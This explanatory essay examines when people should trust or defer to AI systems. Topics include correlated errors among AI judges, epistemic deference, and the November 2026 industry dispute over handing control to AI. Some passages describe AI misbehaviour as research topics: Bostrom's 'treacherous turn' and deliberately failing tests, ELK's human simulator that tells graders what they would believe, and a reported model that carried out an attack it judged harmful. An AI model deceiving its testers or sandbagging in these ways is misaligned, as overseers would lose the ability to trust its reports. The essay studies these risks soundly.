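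In Goel and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Similarity might not be the cause, since the researchers had no way to change it without also changing the models' abilities. Anyone using an AI judge can still measure the bias by having it grade some answers that people have already checked.

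Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poorly qualified, but a good applicant whom all the models underrate gains little by applying elsewhere.

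### How many independent forecasts three models are worth

Averaging reduces noise, but by less when the judges' errors are correlated. If *n* judges have errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two is *r*, then

variance of the mean = variance × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

If the judges' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging *n* judges reduces the variance to 1/*n* of its original size. In general, the average of *n* judges is as good as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent judges.

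*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

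For three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the variance of the mean is (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3, or about 85% of a single model's variance. Averaging the three therefore reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent models would. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, but by this formula that is the limit approached as more models with the same correlation are added. The table compares these models with judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, which is in the range Spiro cites for human forecasters.

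| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 10 judges | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula covers only the variation in the errors. The three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of about 11 points.

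The correlation of 0.77 partly reflects how Spiro defined an error. Two forecasters can have highly correlated errors without sharing any beliefs, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who know nothing might make forecasts that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The 0.25 is common to both, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. The same problem may affect the correlations that Byun and Wilder found for forecasts of real events.

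To separate the effect of shared beliefs from that of shared outcomes, we would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions, but the range Spiro cites for people comes from earlier research. Averaging the models would still help as little as the formula implies, because averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty of the outcome.

The models did lack some of the same knowledge, since the events were more predictable than their forecasts suggest. The Metaculus community's combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. This comparison favours the community because its members could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background.

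### Spiro's claim that the models inherited human bias

Spiro also argues that the models learned their errors from human biases in their training data. Spiro compared how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of events in five subjects, including technology and health. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when the community could hardly have copied language models, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87.

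This is weak evidence, because the correlation rests on only five subjects and technology contributes much of it. On the technology questions, of which there were only 16 from that period, the models overestimated by 24.9 percentage points and people by 25.0. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Even with all five subjects, it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. On questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, which is also compatible with chance.

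The match could also arise because people and models were judged against the same outcomes. If several technologies arrived later than a sensible forecaster would have expected, both would appear to have overestimated them. Biased articles about technology might still have misled both, but we can't tell from this comparison.

Spiro found no clear sign that models influenced people's forecasts. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted. But because the models' predictions were often right, people learning more about the events could explain the movement. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters who may be less likely than others to copy a model.

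### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

People often treat agreement between two sources as independent confirmation even when both rely on the same evidence. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this neglect can make an accurate AI system harmful to the person using it.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to have an illness as not, then gets a test result that is four times as likely if the patient is ill. The odds of illness are now 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI system reads the same result and also reports 80%. If the doctor treats this report as new evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The report adds no evidence, but if the treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, the doctor will now prescribe it when they shouldn't.

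Someone who reasoned perfectly could never expect to do worse with extra information, because they could ignore it, but in Amin and colleagues' model, a person who neglects the correlation between their own evidence and the AI's can do worse. If the two rely mostly on different evidence, advice from even a weak AI helps. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more capable one improves them. With a large overlap, leaving the decision entirely to the person or entirely to the AI is always better than having the AI advise the person. These are mathematical results, and which case applies to a real doctor depends on how much evidence they share with the AI and how they use its advice.

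The first example in this section shows how misleading agreement can be. On yes-or-no questions, a person and an AI whose errors are independent will both be wrong on 50 of the 8,600 questions on which they agree, or 0.6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they will both be wrong on 312 of the 9,124 questions on which they agree, or 3.4%. In that case, a person who assumes the errors are independent will underestimate the chance that an agreed answer is wrong by a factor of nearly six.

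Several AI systems can give the same false reassurance if they learned a misconception from the same web pages, and the user may have read those pages too. In such cases, new evidence is more useful than another opinion. If a doctor and an AI system have both read the same blurred scan, the doctor will probably learn more from taking a clearer scan than from asking a second AI system about the blurred one.

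## When greater accuracy justifies trusting an AI system

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether patients have a certain illness. The doctor is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 95%. If they disagree about one patient and no further test is available, should the doctor adopt the AI's answer?

According to the *track-record argument*, greater accuracy can justify trusting an AI system. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the argument to explain why people should sometimes follow a practical authority, such as a government, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that you can treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Their belief should then replace your other reasons instead of being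 added to them, which philosophers call *preemption*. Preemption is a strong form of deference, which means adopting a judgement because of its source without settling the question yourself.

The table shows 1,000 cases in which the doctor and the AI make independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

A doctor who always accepts the AI's answer gets 950 cases right. The doctor's own answer differs from the AI's in 230 cases, and the AI is right in 190 of them. If the doctor instead overrules the AI in a random third of these 230 cases, the total falls to 900.

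But doctors don't choose at random when to overrule the AI. Perhaps 30 of the disagreements concern patients who mentioned something that never reached the AI, and the doctor is right about 25 of those. Overruling the AI in just those 30 cases raises the total to 970. So the argument shows only that doctors should defer to the AI unless they have a reason to think a case is an exception.

### Deferring by default

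In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to a future AI far more capable than people. He argued that its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to it "whenever feasible". He called this the principle of epistemic deference.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that when an existing AI system is reliable, its output should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, because some narrow systems improve faster than human experts and don't get tired. He also suggests that AI works without social or economic pressures, but this is doubtful for language models, since companies sell them and may train them to please raters.

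Lange rejects full replacement for three reasons. An AI may lack a fact that the user knows, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it has already taken everything into account. People may also keep relying on a bad source of information because an AI shows none of the hesitation that might make them doubt a human expert. And if the AI gives no reasons, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with its verdict will not understand the case.

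He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

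Lange presents this as a way of combining the AI's output with the user's own evidence, but it gives the same answer as preemption whenever none of the conditions holds. When one does hold, it doesn't specify how much weight the AI should have. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey argues that no general policy is right, whether we always add an authority's view to our own reasons or always replace our reasons with it.

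The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But people who feel free to overrule a formula may treat too many cases as exceptions. A doctor can check for this by recording each decision to overrule and later counting how many were correct. In the example above, the doctor was right in 25 of 30 such cases, but overruling would have reduced accuracy if the doctor had been right in fewer than 15.

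The third condition needs care too. Agreement from a second AI may add little, because different models often share errors.

Lange hopes his rule will stop experts from losing their skills, since they have to keep looking for reasons not to defer, but he gives no evidence that it would. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who had AI help did much worse on questions the AI got wrong, even though they were free to disagree with it.

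He also concludes that few current systems meet his requirements, and that medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest. Any such assessment goes out of date quickly. Lange cites a 2024 report that AI still struggled with competition-level mathematics, but by 2026 AI had solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Does an authority need to understand?

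The philosopher Rico Hauswald defends the idea of artificial epistemic authorities in a 2025 paper of that name. Some definitions would rule them out by requiring an authority to have beliefs and communicate its reasons. According to Lange, Hauswald holds a functional view, on which an authority only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange adds that if some AI systems already play this role, we should give up the definitions that require beliefs. Zagzebski's account also leaves room for artificial authorities. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, it allows an authority to be an object or even a strategy.

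In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. They hold that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be an expert and an authority. Any obligation would then be to trust the hybrid, not the AI.

The track-record argument doesn't depend on the AI being an expert in this sense. A thermometer understands nothing about heat, but we still trust its reading over how warm something feels. Understanding matters if it helps a person or system notice when a usual rule no longer applies. GPT-5 failed to notice this when it called two shapes equal in altered illusions where they plainly differed. A track record that included enough unusual cases would reveal such failures, so we can test for them without first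 deciding whether the system understands anything.

A combination of people and AI does not automatically deserve more trust than either alone. In most of the experiments on choosing between people's and models' answers, the combination was hardly more accurate than the better of the two.

### From questions we can check to questions we can't

An AI system's track record covers only questions whose answers somebody could score, but people most want help with other questions, such as which research project to fund or whether a company's strategy will work over 20 years.

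Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the questions that people can check and 60% of those they can't, while a person is right on 75% of both. The AI's record justifies deferring to it on the checkable questions. But anyone who also deferred to it on the rest would be right on 60% of them instead of 75%, and nobody would notice because people can't check those answers.

A model's skill may grow fastest where we can measure it, because developers can train it directly against questions with automatic tests. Its measured accuracy could therefore be higher than its accuracy on other questions, though the gap could also go the other way. Models have produced new proofs that a program can check, but have done little better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers prefer.

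Some answers cannot be checked now but can be checked later. A developer can ask a model to forecast the results of experiments that will finish next year, then score the forecasts when the results are in. If the model does as well on these as on questions with known answers, we have better grounds for trusting it on similar questions that nobody will ever score. Other questions have parts that we can check now. We may be unable to verify a 20-year plan, but we can verify its sales figures and arithmetic. If these are correct, the plan is somewhat more credible, though it may still fail because of a judgement that we could not check this way.

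A track record is also specific to one version of a system. If a hospital spends two years testing a model, the developer may have replaced it by the time the results appear. The newer version will often be better on average but may fail on cases the old one got right.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

If people score an AI's answers, it can earn a perfect record by predicting what they will think. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

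*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. Its developers want it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They watch the camera footage, write down what they think the right answers are, and train the AI to match them. At least two kinds of system would do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what is true according to the AI's internal model of the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

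The translator and the simulator give the same answers as long as the footage shows what is really happening. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

The problem is worse when the people who write the answers make mistakes. If they are wrong about 50 of 1,000 training questions, the simulator matches all 1,000 of their answers and the translator only 950. Training would therefore favour the simulator, and its record would look flawless. Christiano and colleagues examined a series of training methods meant to favour the translator and found a way each might fail.

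This matters most for the claim that AI can correct human errors. A human simulator couldn't do that, because it would repeat every misconception its graders held, even if it had the information to avoid them. Watanabe and colleagues suspected a similar problem behind Qwen's errors on their little-known illusion, although guessing could also explain those errors.

To tell the two apart, researchers need questions that they can answer correctly but the graders would get wrong. Chandra and colleagues found some by accident, when GPT-6 Astra correctly solved physics problems that the specialists had got wrong. A system that only predicted what the specialists believed would have repeated their errors. This is good evidence about physics calculations, where developers can train models on answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. It is weaker evidence about subjects where most of the training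 signal came from human approval.

### Rare errors and average accuracy

Every error lowers accuracy by the same amount, but some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a person makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and each error costs €100, for a total of €5,000. An AI makes ten errors in the same decisions. Nine cost €100 each, and the tenth, which no person would have made, costs €10,000. The AI makes a fifth as many errors, but they cost €10,900, more than twice as much.

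A short trial can easily miss a rare but disastrous error. If the error happens once in 1,000 decisions on average, a trial of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it. We need about 3,000 decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. This kind of testing is hopeless for an error that happens once in a million decisions and kills thousands of people.

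Using the same model in many places adds to the problem. A doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients, but if a thousand hospitals use a model with a blind spot, they may all fail on the same day when something unusual happens.

People also make rare and terrible errors, so none of this favours people in general. It does mean that a comparison has to consider how harmful errors are as well as how many there are. An organisation can often keep most of the benefit of an accurate AI by accepting its answer in ordinary cases and adding a safeguard where a mistake would be irreversible. For example, a pharmacy might let a system choose doses while a simple program blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

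### Accuracy and aims

A financial adviser may know more about investments than any of their clients and still recommend the fund that pays the highest commission. The adviser's knowledge is a reason to trust them only if they use it on the client's behalf. The same is true of an AI system that can act or choose what to tell people.

A model may not act on its own judgement of right and wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often judged a certain attack on a software project to be harmful when asked about it separately. Yet the model was no less likely to carry out the attack when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Its answers to a questionnaire about harm would have been misleading about how it would behave.

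An obvious remedy is to test how a system behaves before relying on it. John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) examines Bostrom's reply. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals. If it were intelligent enough, it might realise that people are testing it and behave well until they can no longer stop it, which he calls a "treacherous turn". It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

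Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, and many philosophers take that as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that our minds are too limited for us to conclude that suffering has no purpose just because we can't see one. If Bostrom is right, we likewise can't conclude that an AI system is safe just because it seems safe.

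Danaher says this may be absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow just because past sunrises can't prove it. If so, we should go on trusting careful tests. Or it may be right, in which case we should worry even more than Bostrom does, shut down AI research and hope that no existing system is already deceiving us. Danaher doesn't choose between these views, but asks what standard the debate should use, since a mere possibility can otherwise outweigh any amount of evidence.

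It is more useful to ask how probable harmful aims are than whether they are possible. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system has harmful aims, and that a system with good aims would certainly pass a particular test. If a harmful system would fail it half the time, a pass lowers the chance of harmful aims to about 5%. If a harmful system would recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 10%, even after a thousand such tests. Good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of good aims the harder it would be for a harmful system to fake. Developers can improve the evidence by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or by examining the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

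The philosopher Steve Petersen is more optimistic about superintelligent systems in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He starts from a point that Bostrom accepts, that nobody can write out a complex goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip still counts if there is no paper left to clip. A superintelligence would have to learn the details of its goals, and Petersen argues that it would do so by making its goals and beliefs cohere. He thinks this kind of reasoning could lead the system toward ethics, and that an ethical superintelligence is therefore more probable than Bostrom allows.

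Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's counterexample of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He hopes to answer it by showing that a superintelligence would also hold beliefs that lead it to ethical conclusions. Even if he is right about superintelligence, his argument doesn't cover less capable systems. The model in the UK test evidently had information that counted against the attack but went ahead anyway.

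Bostrom's warning limits the principle of deference he sets out in the same book. A superintelligence whose beliefs were almost always true could still lie to us whenever that suited its goals. Its superior knowledge would give us reason to believe what it told us only if we already had grounds for thinking it honest.

### Using flawed judgement to find a better judge

Everything so far assumes that people can establish that an AI is more accurate than they are. But they have to use their own judgement to do that. If that judgement is flawed, why should anyone rely on it to decide that the AI is better?

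The philosopher William Alston studied a general form of this problem, called *epistemic circularity*. We can't show that our senses are reliable without using them at some point. If we check our sight by touch, for example, we rely on touch. Alston concluded that nobody can have "full reflective justification", which would require supporting every belief and every source of belief without taking any for granted.

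Zagzebski accepts this and argues that the most rational response is to trust our own faculties anyway. She says that to be consistent, we must then also place some trust in other people, who have the same kind of faculties, and more trust in those we judge better at finding the truth. She doesn't claim to have refuted the sceptic. One of her critics, Matthew Benton, asks why it wouldn't be just as rational to lose trust in ourselves once we find we can't have the justification we wanted.

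Alston's problem affects every belief, including the belief that AI is unreliable, so it gives us no reason to distrust AI in particular. The more practical worry is that specific human errors will distort the comparison between AI and people.

Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and uses their own answers to grade four AI systems. The first three systems make errors that are independent of the person's.

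| System | True accuracy | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% |
| B | 95% | 77% |
| C | 100% | 80% |
| D, which copies the person | 80% | 100% |

With enough questions, this fallible person ranks A, B and C correctly, because the person's mistakes lower all three scores without changing their order. So someone with flawed judgement can identify a better judge. But this method fails badly with D, which gets the highest score because it shares all of the person's mistakes. The circularity that matters in practice is therefore the human simulator problem again, which we can reduce by using evidence that doesn't depend on the judgement in question.

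Successful predictions are one source of such evidence. An engineer may be poor at judging which machines will break down next month. But if an AI names 20 machines and 19 of them break down, while only a few of the others do, the engineer can see that the predictions were good. This takes much simpler abilities than predicting breakdowns, such as recognising a broken machine and counting.

Checking results against independent methods also helps. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading. People first had to use their senses to confirm that thermometers rise in things that are plainly hotter. They could then compare thermometers with one another, including ones that used different liquids or gases, and they came to trust thermometers even where their own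 sensations conflicted. People could come to trust an AI's reading of a scan in the same way if it agreed with later biopsies and with blood tests that measured something else.

Mathematics offers the most complete answer. A proof checker tests every step, so we can trust a theorem without trusting the person or AI system that proved it. A valid proof remains valid even if a system with harmful aims wrote it. We still have to trust the checking program and the rules it applies, and people must confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but all of this is far easier to inspect than a large neural network.

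Few decisions can be proved correct. A program can verify that a bridge design meets a formal specification, but not that the specification allows for every load the bridge will carry. When a proof is possible, however, it is enough to justify trusting the decision, whatever the system's track record.

### "AI is flawed, so don't trust it"

The opposite mistake is to reject an AI system because it has a known flaw, without checking whether people do worse. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI support missed about a fifth of cancers, while screening by two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter. A patient who insisted on the two radiologists because the AI makes errors would be choosing the programme that misses more cancers.

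A list of an AI's faults is not enough to decide whether to trust it. We also need to know how often people make errors on the same task, and how much harm those errors do. Many of the measurements that critics cite lack this comparison. For instance, people did not take the test used to measure how often models guess when they don't know an answer.

An AI system should also be compared with the help a person would actually get. Someone with a legal problem might otherwise consult an experienced lawyer, a hurried one, or nobody. An AI that is worse than the experienced lawyer could still be better than the hurried one or no help at all. The same standard can count against AI, such as when doctors in a study did worse than a machine but had no access to the textbooks or colleagues they would normally consult.

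Distrust can still be reasonable before anyone has compared the system with the alternative. Lange argues that users are right not to defer to a system that has no demonstrated record or has shown repeated biases. They distrust it because nobody has shown that it is better. Discovering one more error would add little to that reason, and a good trial could remove it.

### The dispute of November 2026

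AI companies began quarrelling publicly in November 2026 over how much to defer to AI. On 25 November, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), about a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report based on sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. The sources said that some employees associated with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that people will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this account, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains its model Claude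 to preserve human control.

Rivals had objected to such a handover. Three days earlier, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future".

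In *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*, Nash quotes Wang as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" once AI is a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

The disagreement predates the Axios report. In June, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quoted Joshua Achiam, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI, on how Anthropic and OpenAI differ. "Should a loving ensouled machine God watch over humanity? Vote Anthropic," he wrote. He said those who wanted humanity to have "the tools of its own progress and destiny" should vote OpenAI. He worried that the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values might give Claude a mandate to decide who should be granted power.

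Amodei replied to the Axios report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He wrote that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

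Amodei separated this from letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. Amodei described his views on automation as more mixed. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he warned of job losses and of AI improving itself faster than people can supervise. He also cautioned against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research, because the systems producing it may not be trustworthy. Governments, society, companies and individuals should share the decisions about how much autonomy AI gets.

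His critics could point to earlier remarks that he did not address. According to The Straits Times, he told *The New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people and other AI systems. The February remark could fit his distinction if he meant tasks such as steering a car away from a crash. The prediction is harder to reconcile with it, although he may not have wanted what he predicted.

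Everyone named here has a commercial interest in the dispute. Amodei accused rivals of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" while doing nothing different in their products, and those rivals benefit if customers see Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge.

### Believing an AI and obeying it

The track-record argument supports deferring to an AI on facts, but much of the November dispute was about what to do given the facts. Suppose an AI with an excellent record predicts that closing a city road to cars would prevent two deaths a year and add five minutes to 10,000 daily journeys. The city council may have good reason to believe both figures, but members who accept them can still disagree about whether to close the road.

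If the council handed the decision to the AI, the system would also settle how much people's time is worth compared with their safety. Residents could no longer vote out whoever made the choice. And although the council could stop taking the AI's advice if the forecasts became less accurate, it might be unable to take back powers it had given up.

Zagzebski modelled her account of authority over belief on Raz's account of political authority, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees that an authority's word can replace our own reasons for a belief, but argues that the analogy overlooks important differences. One difference is that someone's greater accuracy is directly relevant to whether I should believe them, but it is much less clear that it gives them a right to rule me. For example, my neighbour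 may know far better than I do how I should spend my money, but that doesn't give them a right to spend it.

We cannot apply the track-record argument to moral questions, because nobody has a set of them with agreed answers on which to score a machine against people. If we graded it by our own moral views, we would reward it for agreeing with us, including where we are wrong. This problem would remain even if moral questions had true answers and a superintelligence were better at finding them, which is roughly what Bostrom suggests when he proposes leaving part of the work of choosing an AI's values to the AI itself.

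The line between supplying facts and making decisions can also blur in practice. A council may keep its legal powers but accept every forecast, never ask which options the AI left out and no longer employ anyone who could check. The AI can then largely determine the council's decisions through the facts it selects. To keep control, the council needs other sources of advice and staff who can tell when the forecasts are wrong.
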